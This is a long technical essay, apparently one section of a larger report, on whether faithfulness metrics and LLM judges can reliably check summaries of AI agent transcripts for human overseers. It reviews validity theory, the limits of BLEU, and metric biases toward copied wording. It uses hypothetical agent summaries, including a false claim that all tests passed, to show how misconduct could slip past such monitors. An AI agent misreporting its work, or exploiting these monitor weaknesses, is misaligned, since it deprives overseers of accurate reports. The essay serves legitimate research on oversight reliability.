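Claims that something did not happen are the most difficult for an overseer. "The agent did not open any customer records" would justify not reading the transcript, yet no single passage supports it. Only the absence of such an access from the entire transcript can. An entailment model that compares the sentence with one chunk at a time will probably label every chunk neutral and mark a true claim as unsupported. A rule that counts the absence of a recorded access as support will approve the claim even when the log is incomplete, so it could approve a false one.

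Two metrics may treat these cases differently and still both work as designed. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness can persuade the first that it doesn't. Similarly, labels from annotators who followed a strict rule about inference can't show that a metric suits an overseer who needs the lenient one.

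Missing and disputed definitions are common across AI evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (test sets with a scoring method) for large language models. The review started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, narrowed them down by keywords and an automated screen, and had 29 experts assess the rest. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the papers offered a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since second reviewers assessed 46 of the papers and their agreement with the first reviewers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

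### Planting errors to test a metric

An early attempt to say what a valid faithfulness metric must do came from Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*. They set five conditions:

1. Boundedness: scores fall between a known low point and a known high point. Gabriel and colleagues used a random, unrelated summary for the low point and a human-written summary of the source for the high point.
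2. Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
3. Robustness: this holds for different types of error.
4. Generality: the other conditions hold for different kinds of text.
5. Human correlation: the score agrees with human judgments of faithfulness.

One sensitivity test used 500 pairs of source and summary from each of three collections, two of news and one of written dialogues, with one, two or three errors planted in the human-written summaries. ROUGE-L failed on the one-sentence BBC summaries. Its average score rose from 9.42 to 9.55, when it should have fallen, as the number of planted errors not involving names or other entities went from one to three.

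FEQA, a question-answering metric, passed this test, as its scores fell when errors accumulated. But on 250 model-written BBC summaries that people had checked, its scores had a correlation of 0.04 with the level of error, whereas a working metric would show a clearly negative correlation. Planted errors are evidently not a good enough substitute for the errors that models make, so the fifth condition is also necessary.

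The sensitivity test is also easier to pass than it looks. BERTScore's correlation with the number of planted errors was a perfect −1.00, but Gabriel and colleagues calculated it from only three averages, one for each number of errors. For errors other than wrong entities, those averages fell from 83.56 to 83.26. A drop that small shows up in an average over 500 summaries, but ordinary variation between summaries would probably hide it in a single summary.

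Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, test individual outputs instead, though for tasks such as chatbot replies and travel plans rather than for faithfulness. They define two quantities:

- Sensitivity is the share of outputs whose score drops after a deliberate degradation.
- Stability is 1 minus the average change in score after an edit that leaves quality the same.

Changing "255 tests passed" to "All 256 tests passed" should lower a faithfulness score, and changing it to "255 tests succeeded" should not. A metric needs both sensitivity to errors and stability under rewording, since one that gives every summary the same score is perfectly stable but detects no errors. A test of sensitivity that checks only whether the score falls would count a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 as a success, even though both scores would pass any likely threshold.

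Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden set a stricter standard in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argue that a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. Correlations, however good, are not enough. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) cites them for a milder version, which requires differences in scores to correspond to differences in the construct.

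The causal standard suggests an experiment in which the summary stays the same and the transcript changes. Suppose a researcher edits the test log so that all 256 tests pass. Summary B's score should rise, and its length and style can't explain the rise because the summary hasn't changed. Word overlap could still explain it, since the new log may contain the phrase "256 tests passed". As a control, the researcher could restore the original log and add the same phrase somewhere that doesn't support the claim, such as a note that the team hopes to see 256 tests passed by Friday. The score should then stay low.

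### Faithfulness or copying?

A metric's score may respond to whether the source supports the summary and still depend heavily on something else. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a way to check for this. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure agrees with measures of other constructs no more than the real relationship between the constructs would produce. According to Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske wanted a practical procedure because the nomological network was valuable in theory but came with no method.

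The design needs at least two properties, which Campbell and Fiske call traits, and at least two methods that can each measure both. For example, the traits could be faithfulness and copying, and the methods could be an entailment model and an LLM judge. Each method scores the same few hundred summaries for faithfulness in the usual way. For copying, the judge rates how much of the source's wording a summary reuses, while the entailment model counts a summary sentence as copied if it and a source sentence entail each other. The entailment measure is rough because it also counts close paraphrases.

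The four sets of scores give six correlations. Campbell and Fiske arrange such correlations in a grid, with the reliability of each measure on the diagonal. The table shows two invented outcomes of testing the entailment model's faithfulness score.

| Scores compared | What they share | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness by entailment model, faithfulness by judge | Trait | 0.70 | 0.40 |
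| Copying by entailment model, copying by judge | Trait | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness by entailment model, copying by entailment model | Method | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness by judge, copying by judge | Method | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness by entailment model, copying by judge | Neither | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness by judge, copying by entailment model | Neither | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Outcome 1 supports the metric. The metric's scores agree well with the judge's faithfulness scores and only slightly with either measure of copying. The slight agreement with copying is not a concern, because the source usually supports a copied sentence.

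Outcome 2 counts against the metric, which correlates at 0.40 with the judge's faithfulness scores but at 0.65 with the judge's copying scores. The 0.65 is the most damaging figure in the table because the two measures share neither a trait nor a method, so the quirks of one model can't explain it. The 0.80 is less conclusive by itself because it might come from the way the entailment model scores everything.

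Even so, the table can't prove which measure is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures disagree unexpectedly, the problem may lie in either measure or in how the construct is understood. The judge might be the one that measures faithfulness badly, and having people read some of the summaries carefully would help settle that. The sample should also include faithful paraphrases and copied but misleading sentences, because if every faithful summary is also a copy, we can't tell whether a metric separates faithfulness from copying.

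Xiao and colleagues built a table of this kind from expert ratings of 1,700 news summaries. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (the dataset's term for faithfulness). The experts' consistency ratings correlated well with one another, at 0.68 to 0.79. Coherence and relevance were harder to tell apart, because a single expert's ratings for the two correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as different experts' ratings for coherence alone did.

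The same study shows how a metric can fail on discriminant evidence. G-Eval prompts a GPT model for a separate score on each quality. Its coherence score, from GPT-4, correlated 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings. On consistency, G-Eval agreed with the experts slightly better than SummaQA, a question-answering metric. Xiao and colleagues still preferred SummaQA as a measure of consistency because it responded only to that quality.

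In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning on a much larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and focused on the 48 that remained after they excluded those with saturated or format-sensitive results. They checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. For safety concepts such as refusal and bias, the rankings often correlated weakly or negatively. Reasoning benchmarks were not clearly distinct from knowledge benchmarks, since their rankings agreed about as well with those from knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, possibly because a model can miss BBQ's correct answers through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice.

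Of Desai and colleagues' results, the one on scoring methods matters most for faithfulness metrics. Using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each contributed to the similarity of two benchmarks. With three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats into LLM judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared. They caution that weak correlations may reflect a many-sided concept rather than a bad benchmark, and that they did not remove the effect of general ability. These benchmarks also score models, not summaries. Still, the result is a good reason to give less weight to agreement between two LLM judges as convergent evidence, because the judges are close to being a single method. Jacobs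 and Wallach warn more generally that agreement with measures nobody has validated can give a false sense of security.

### Validity for a particular use

As Xiao and colleagues explain, the psychologist Samuel Messick called for evidence for the inferences that people draw from a score, rather than for the test itself. He also treated the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of US school districts that used statistical scores of teachers' effectiveness in decisions about resources and jobs. Schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers by teaching to the test. A less obvious consequence of relying on a faithfulness score is that overseers who trust it open fewer transcripts, so they are less likely to discover the cases in which it was wrong.

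Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turns this idea into a procedure. Anyone who proposes a use for a score should write out the inferences that lead from a performance to a decision, then test the doubtful ones. The five premises for relying on a faithfulness score form an argument of this kind. Good evidence for one premise doesn't make up for the failure of another. For example, a metric that agrees with readers about every summary of a news article may still misjudge summaries of a 500,000-token transcript.

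Borsboom and colleagues reject this broader notion of validity. For them, a test either measures a property or doesn't, and whether to use it is a separate question. A metric that gave Summary A a perfect score could therefore be valid and still unsuitable for deciding whether to open the transcript. An overseer has to answer both questions under either definition of validity.

Wallach and colleagues say validity should be re-examined whenever an instrument is used in a new context, and that high stakes require stronger evidence. Ranking news summarizers and judging whether one summary of an agent's run is faithful are different uses, even if the same program does both. A ranking combines scores from many summaries, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a judgment about one summary rests on a single score. A wrong judgment can also do more harm, since misconduct may go unnoticed,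 while a wrong ranking leads a team to use the second-best summarizer.

Evidence of validity in one setting can sometimes carry over to another. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists can speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room because a theory connects the entirely different ways of measuring them. No comparable theory explains why a model that detects unsupported sentences about news should also detect them in a summary of an agent's log. Until there is one, the evidence has to come from tests on individual summaries of real transcripts.

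## Agreement with human judgment

The second premise for relying on a score is that it agrees with competent readers about individual summaries. Studies of metrics routinely compare scores with human ratings, and some report correlations above 0.9. But many of these correlations are calculated from averages over hundreds of texts, and one unusually bad system in the sample can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The human ratings can also be wrong.

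### Measures of agreement

Suppose readers and a metric have both scored the same summaries. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the readers' score for summary i, yᵢ is the metric's score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Each summary adds one product to the top of the fraction. The product is positive if both scores are on the same side of their averages and very large if both are far from them, so one summary with extreme scores can outweigh all the others.

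Two other measures use only the order of the scores. Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks. Kendall's τ counts pairs:

τ = (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q)

P is the number of pairs that the metric and the readers rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. Researchers adjust the formula when there are ties. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are ranked in the same order.

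Readers often label a summary faithful or unfaithful instead of scoring it. Agreement can then be measured by the AUC, the probability that the metric scores a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one. For example, if a metric gives three faithful summaries 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfaithful ones 0.7 and 0.3, the faithful summary scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

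Balanced accuracy requires a threshold score that a summary must reach to pass. It is the average of the share of faithful summaries that pass and the share of unfaithful summaries that fail. With a threshold of 0.5, all three faithful summaries pass and one of the two unfaithful ones fails, so balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Researchers prefer it to ordinary accuracy because a metric that passes everything gets a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, but would get an ordinary accuracy of 0.95 on a test set where 95% of the summaries are faithful.

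All of these measures can describe agreement about summarizers or agreement about summaries. For system-level agreement, researchers average each summarizer's scores over many texts and then correlate the averages. For summary-level agreement, they compare the scores of individual summaries. The two can differ completely, as in this invented example with two summarizers and three transcripts:

| | Transcript 1 | Transcript 2 | Transcript 3 | Average |
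|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer P, readers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Summarizer P, metric | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Summarizer Q, readers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Summarizer Q, metric | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The metric gets the average for each summarizer exactly right, but among each summarizer's summaries it gives the worst one the highest score. Even a correlation over all six summaries would hide this, because the large difference between the two summarizers outweighs the errors within each and brings the correlation to 0.71. That correlation would not help an overseer who uses only summarizer P.

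### What happened with BLEU

Machine translation researchers faced the same questions with BLEU, a word-overlap metric. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it in *BLEU* (2002) and tested it on translations of 500 Chinese sentences by three commercial programs and two people. The programs scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the people scored 0.19 and 0.26. Human judges ranked the five in the same order. On other sets that mixed human and machine translations, Papineni (2002) reported correlations with human judgment of 0.99 for Chinese and 0.98 for Arabic. In *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality*, Coughlin (2003) independently compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations and found that they agreed closely if the test data stayed the same or the sample was large enough.

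According to a footnote in the 2002 paper, BLEU has to match human judgment only on average over a whole test set, and its scores for single sentences will often differ from people's. Including both people and programs also made the test easier, because a metric can get a high correlation just by separating two groups that are far apart.

In a 2005 public evaluation of Arabic translation, BLEU agreed with human judges when comparing similar systems but failed on an entry that was different and better. The judges ranked that entry first of seven, while BLEU ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), attribute this to how the entry was made. English speakers who did not work from the Arabic had chosen among machine translations of phrases and edited the result. The other six entries were all automatic systems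 of one type, and most had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores. The correlation between BLEU and the judges' ratings of how much meaning each entry preserved was about 0.93 among those six, but about 0.37 with the edited entry included.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also show that BLEU only weakly constrains word order. It checks order only through short runs of matching words, so they could rearrange one 18-word sentence in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score, and most of the results would be gibberish.

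In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, its original purpose, but not for evaluating individual texts, testing scientific hypotheses, or any use outside translation.

Automatic metrics can agree with people much better on averages than on individual texts. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, notes that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 at the system level but below 0.5 for single sentences. In one example, a program translated a sentence meaning "Lanzmann wrote" but left the name in Chinese characters. People rated the result far below average, but its sentence-level BLEU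 score was 0.71. A good paraphrase about the closure of two factories scored only 0.07.

### Outliers and close scores

A high system-level correlation can itself be an illusion. Here are invented scores for five summarizers:

| Summarizer | Readers' average | Metric's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Pearson's correlation is +0.99 over all five summarizers. Without summarizer 5 it is −0.99, because the metric ranks the four good summarizers in reverse order. Summarizer 5 contributes about 80% of the numerator in Pearson's formula. The rank-based measures are less affected by it. Over all five, Spearman's correlation is 0 and Kendall's τ is −0.2, since the metric correctly orders only the four pairs that include summarizer 5. Summarizer 5 is bad enough to spot without a metric, and a team that used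 the metric to choose among the other four would pick the worst of them.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found real cases that come close to this. In a 2019 competition with 22 English-to-German translation systems, removing two outliers lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.92 to −0.01 for a metric called YiSi-2, and from 0.97 to 0.81 for BLEU. They identify outliers from the human scores alone, so that a metric's errors stay in the data. A system counts as an outlier if its distance from the median is more than 2.5 times a measure of the typical spread. In the invented example, summarizer 5 is more than 17 times that spread from the median, and the others are all within 1.4 times.

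Removing outliers doesn't always lower a metric's correlation with human judgment. For Gujarati into English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97, and for Lithuanian into English it was high either way. Correlations over a handful of systems are also unstable. For German into English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth and disagreed perfectly on the top four, although three systems were in both groups. The −0.99 in the example would therefore be weak evidence that the metric prefers bad summarizers, but good evidence that the +0.99 means little.

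Mathur and colleagues then examined whether a difference in scores between two systems reflects a difference in quality. Published papers typically reported gains of 1 or 2 BLEU points (on a scale of 100). Across 1,362 pairs of systems, gains of that size corresponded to an improvement in human judgments only about half the time. Even among pairs 3 to 5 points apart, about a quarter were of similar quality.

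Summarization metrics agree less with human ratings when the summarizers being compared have similar scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared metrics with human ratings on two collections of news summaries, with 16 and 25 summarizers. Over all pairs of summarizers, Kendall's τ between ROUGE and human ratings was 0.45 in the first collection and 0.73 in the second. New summarizers usually beat older ones by about half a ROUGE point, so Deutsch and colleagues repeated the calculation using only pairs within half a point of each other. The correlations dropped to 0.08 and 0.0. BERTScore did better, but its correlation in the first collection also dropped, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

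There are few such close pairs, and people may not be able to tell them apart reliably either, so Deutsch and colleagues present these numbers as best estimates rather than firm conclusions. The human ratings also measured whether a summary contained the important content, not whether it was faithful. Deutsch and colleagues add that a field that keeps improving its ROUGE scores will probably produce better summarizers over time, even if many individual gains are not real.

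### Faithfulness metrics against human labels

The best test of faithfulness metrics here is LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark released with the MiniCheck checkers. It combines 11 datasets in which people marked whether a source supports a claim. Some of the claims come from summaries and others from answers to questions. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran two LLM judges and three checkers from the MiniCheck family on it. They split one dataset into four, making 14. The table gives each metric's average over the 14, in percent, and includes AlignScore, the older trained metric, for comparison.

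| Metric | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims that pass | Supported claims that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.9 | 34.1 | 12.1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 76.7 | 30.6 | 16.0 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 73.3 | 24.4 | 29.0 |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.2 | 34.7 | 21.0 |
| AlignScore | 70.5 | 37.3 | 21.6 |

All six metrics perform well above chance. The errors in the middle column matter most to an overseer, and GPT-4-turbo, which has the best balanced accuracy, is among the worst on them. It passed about a third of the unsupported claims. On a set of news summaries where people had labeled whole summaries rather than individual sentences, it passed 71% of the unfaithful ones. That figure is rough because few of those summaries were unfaithful, but it comes from the test in the benchmark closest to the decision an overseer has to make.

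The two judges are versions from January 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so newer judges probably make fewer of these errors, perhaps far fewer. An overseer would still need to know how often the particular judge in use passes unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones, because two judges with the same overall accuracy can differ on both. On a dataset of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4-turbo passed 47% of the unsupported claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B passed 33%, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected many more of the supported ones.

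The two also disagreed about which claims were unsupported. Godbole and Jia found that, among claims flagged by at least one of the two, the share flagged by both was under 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and under 65% on 9. Two teams examining flagged claims to diagnose problems with the same summarizer could therefore read mostly different examples.

The metrics were also unreliable at estimating how often a summarizer makes errors. In one set of dialogue summaries, people found at least one unsupported claim in 49% of one system's summaries. GPT-4-turbo flagged 19% of the same summaries and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 79%, even though their balanced accuracies on that dataset were nearly identical (68.5% and 68.8%). The direction of the error changed on other datasets, so there is no standard correction.

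Two of the biases that Godbole and Jia found would affect summaries of transcripts. First, all the metrics were more likely to reject a supported claim if it shared few word pairs with the source, and more likely to pass an unsupported claim if it shared many. In the summarization datasets, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. Summary B's claim that all 256 tests passed is also false but shares many word pairs with its source. Such surface cues may also explain some of the metrics' agreement with people.

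Second, metrics that split the source into pieces did badly on claims that draw on distant passages. In a test to isolate this effect, on a set of claims from Wikipedia, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly rejected 16% of supported claims when given whole documents and 36% when given chunks of about 500 tokens. Summary C's remark about the customer records could be wrongly rejected for the same reason.

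But the metrics did much better at ranking systems. On six datasets with six systems each, the average Kendall's τ between GPT-4-turbo's ranking and the human one was 0.84, which is about one wrong pair in 15. Pearson's correlation was 0.93. In a slightly larger group of datasets, GPT-4-turbo and the human labels disagreed about whether the difference between two systems was significant for 26% of pairs. But when people found one system significantly better than another, no metric showed the reverse. Six systems are too few for a precise correlation, as Godbole and Jia acknowledge, but these results are good evidence that an LLM judge can identify the better of two clearly different systems.

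### Dialogue, questions and hotels

Metrics that work on one kind of text can fail on another. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ways of detecting hallucinations, meaning output that the source or the facts do not support, on data from dialogue and question answering, not summarization. They scored output from 37 language models, but used existing collections of labeled responses to compare the metrics with human labels.

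GPT-4 was the only metric that agreed with people fairly consistently. Its F1 averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on one group of dialogue data, but 0.49 and 0.53 on two datasets from another benchmark, which is no better than guessing. Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak.

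Metrics can agree with each other because of the makeup of the test data, even when they aren't detecting hallucinations. On two of the paper's datasets, two poor metrics labeled every response a hallucination. They were usually right, because most responses in those datasets were hallucinations. As a result, the two metrics agreed with each other on over 80% of their correct answers, and they also overlapped heavily with the better metrics.

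Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied a commercial use in which a language model writes one-sentence highlights from hotel descriptions. For 120 highlights, they correlated each metric with the percentage of about 20 readers who saw an error. The correlation was 0.63 for simple word overlap with the description, 0.67 for a recent entailment model, and only 0.08 for an older one. The older model was almost useless here, so a good result for one entailment model doesn't show that another will work.

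Next they asked three LLM judges to mark the exact words that were wrong in about 500 highlights. GPT-4o marked 556 errors, often for nonsensical reasons, while each of two groups of human annotators marked just over 300. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few errors, but the ones it marked were accurate. Google's Gemma 3 came closest to the human mix of error types but missed many statements that the description did not cover. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

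Schmidtová and colleagues conclude from these results that no LLM judge matched human performance, but the two human groups also agreed little with each other. On longer descriptions, the overlap between the two groups' marks had an F1 of 0.34, and GPT-4o's overlap with them was lower, at 0.19 and 0.26. On shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, with an F1 of 0.27 for one group and 0.29 for the other, compared with 0.28 between the groups.

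In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of metrics for many kinds of generated text. LLM judges usually agreed with people better than older metrics did, but their correlations were still low to moderate and varied a lot from one method to another.

### How good are the human labels?

The hotel study paid almost £800 for its annotations. It recruited native speakers with good records, ran three pilots and offered a bonus for careful work, but only 24% of the annotators passed both attention checks, which were highlights with obvious errors. The company's own experts reviewed a sample of the errors the annotators had marked and found that slightly over half were not errors. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed the attention check that most annotators failed.

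Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that the length of the source was partly to blame. Annotators who couldn't quickly find a piece of information in the description marked it as an error, although the instructions encouraged them to search the text. Each description covered a single hotel, and annotators would be much more tempted to give up on a transcript of 500,000 tokens.

Human ratings depend heavily on the rater's expertise. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators reassess the output of leading translation systems, along with some human translations. The translators saw the whole document and marked each error with its type and severity. They usually deducted 5 points for a major error and 1 point for a minor one. For Chinese into English, they ranked both human translations above every machine translation. The crowd workers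 in the original competition had rated only one of the human translations, and they ranked it last of nine. They had compared each translation with another English version, not with the Chinese source.

Many automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. For English into German, the metrics' average τ was 0.44 with the original ratings and 0.64 with the professionals' ratings. Poor original ratings had made the metrics look worse than they were. This is the strongest evidence from translation for automatic metrics.

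The better labels also showed that the metrics failed to score human translations above machine translations, although the professionals clearly preferred them. The average τ was 0.64 for machine translations alone, but dropped to 0.12 when Freitag and colleagues added human translations. BLEU had the same problem in 2005. For single segments, mostly a sentence each, the average τ was only 0.23 for German and 0.30 for Chinese.

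Even professionals differ in how harshly they score, with some 20% to 30% more severe or more lenient than the average. Two separate groups of professionals, one marking errors and the other rating from 0 to 6, mostly agreed on the ranking of systems. On single segments their τ was about 0.5, so they ordered roughly three pairs in four the same way.

Noisy labels limit how often a metric's verdicts can match human labels, just as they limit correlation. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of summaries at random. A perfect metric would then agree with 90% of the labels. A metric that is itself wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the annotators, would agree with 82%, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. Counting every disagreement as the metric's error would therefore give an error rate of 18%, nearly twice the true rate of 10%.

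The human ceiling doesn't explain every low score, and agreement will be too high if the metric makes the same mistakes as the annotators. This could easily happen with transcripts, where a tired reader and an LLM judge might both accept the agent's own statement that the tests passed. Agreement near the ceiling then shows that the metric is about as good as those readers, who may not be good enough.

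Better labels are the obvious remedy, and disagreements between the metric and the labels are an easy place to start. Godbole and Jia suggest using a strong metric to find doubtful labels. A careful person could check each disagreement against the relevant passages and decide which was right. That would correct individual labels in either direction, but it would miss errors that the metric and the annotators share. Finding those requires someone to check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

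### Ranking summarizers and passing one summary

A metric that is unreliable on single summaries can still rank summarizers reliably by their average scores. Suppose that on a 100-point scale the true quality of a summarizer's output has a standard deviation of 10, and the metric adds random error with a standard deviation of 20. Its correlation with true quality over single summaries would be 10 ÷ √(10² + 20²), or 0.45. If two such summarizers had true averages of 60 and 55, and the metric scored 400 summaries from each, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The better summarizer would then get the higher average score more than 99.9% of the time.

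This justifies using a metric with good system-level agreement to compare summarizers, as long as its errors are random. If one summarizer paraphrases and the other copies, a metric that penalizes paraphrase will favor the one that copies, however many summaries it scores. The summarizers should also be similar to those researchers tested the metric on, and they should differ by more than the small amounts at which ROUGE and BLEU became unreliable.

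Tracking a trend is also reasonable, but the size of a change can be misleading. If a metric passes a fixed share of unsupported claims and rejects a fixed share of supported ones, the error rate it reports is:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − share of unsupported claims that pass) + (1 − true rate) × share of supported claims that fail

With GPT-4-turbo's averages, a true error rate of 10% would appear as 17.5%, and a true error rate of 20% as 22.9%. A team would see that its summarizer was getting worse, but a doubling of errors would look like an increase of less than a third.

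In principle, the team could solve the formula for the true rate. Godbole and Jia tried this on four datasets, using one system's human labels to correct the estimates for the others, but it made the estimates worse on three. Choosing a new threshold to match the labeled error rate worked better. It cut the average misestimate from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4 on one dataset and from 15.4 to 6.0 on another. So a team that collects a few hundred good labels may be able to use a metric to get a decent estimate of how often a summarizer errs.

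An overseer can't use these correlations to approve a particular summary. In the example with a correlation of 0.45, the random error in a single score would often be 20 points or more, which is twice the typical difference in quality between summaries. A system-level correlation of 0.93 doesn't reduce that error. The overseer needs to know how often summaries with a passing score contain an unsupported claim, which depends on the metric's error rates and on how common such claims are.

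Testing premise 2 would require those error rates for one summarizer's summaries of agent transcripts, measured against the verdicts of people who had searched the transcripts properly. None of the studies above used such summaries. On the texts they used, judges from 2024 missed about a third of unsupported claims, and about half of the unsupported claims in summaries that closely copied the source's wording.

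## What raises a score without making a summary more faithful

The metrics that Godbole and Jia tested may have missed so many errors in closely copied wording because their scores depend partly on copying itself. If so, premise 1 of the argument for relying on a score is only partly true. Premise 3, that the score stays accurate when someone selects, trains or writes summaries to score well, would be even more doubtful, because a summarizer can easily raise its score by copying more.

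### Copying as a rival explanation

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call a feature a spurious correlate if it agrees with human judgment on the usual test data but not on carefully constructed data. They imagine a set of dialogue replies, each either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do very well on that set without measuring whether a reply makes sense in the conversation.

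One study compared faithfulness metrics with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. It used human ratings of news summaries from 16 summarizers. DAE, a trained metric, had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings but 0.76 with density. For FactCC, another trained metric, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.59. Density itself matched the ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC did, although it can't distinguish a true sentence from a false one that copies just as much.

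Density was also as good as the trained metrics at identifying the more faithful of two summarizers. It was correct for 81% of pairs, compared with 80% for DAE and 79% for FactCC. Durmus and colleagues then compared only summarizers that people had rated very faithful and that copied relatively little. Density's accuracy fell to 40% and both trained metrics fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some errors are unsurprising because these summarizers had similar ratings, but results below chance suggest that copying still influenced the metrics where it no longer indicated faithfulness.

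Training can reduce this reliance on copying. Durmus and colleagues built a metric with an extra component that predicts density from the metric's internal representation of a summary, and trained the metric to make that prediction fail. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with density. It ranked 59% of the difficult pairs correctly, which is a large improvement on the 28% for the same model without the extra component, but still not much better than guessing.

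Copying also makes false claims harder to catch. In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) edited claims to make them false while keeping nearly all their words. In one collection of claims from news summaries, FactCC classified 86% correctly before the edits. When they swapped a verb or adjective for its opposite, FactCC recognized only 13% of the altered claims as unsupported, and the accuracy of five other metrics fell by between 23 and 66 percentage points. Edits to numbers and dates reduced FactCC's accuracy to 55%. Adding about 35,000 edited examples to the training data largely fixed the problem, and one version of FactCC improved from recognizing 9% of the swapped opposites to 80%. This kind of training can fix a weakness only after someone has discovered it.

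### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace ran a wider set of tests on six metrics: QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, another trained metric called UniEval, and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. They first trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts on summaries from surface features alone, none of which can establish whether the source supports a particular claim. The features included the word pairs and names that the summary shared with its source, the proportion of new words, and how much shorter the summary was.

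They then used the classifier to sort other summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the classifier confidently gave the right verdict, hard if the classifier gave the wrong verdict and was not especially unsure, and medium otherwise. All six metrics had their highest AUC on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC did much worse on the medium and hard ones. The three trained metrics and GPT-4o-mini did better than those two on the medium summaries, but also did poorly on the hard ones.

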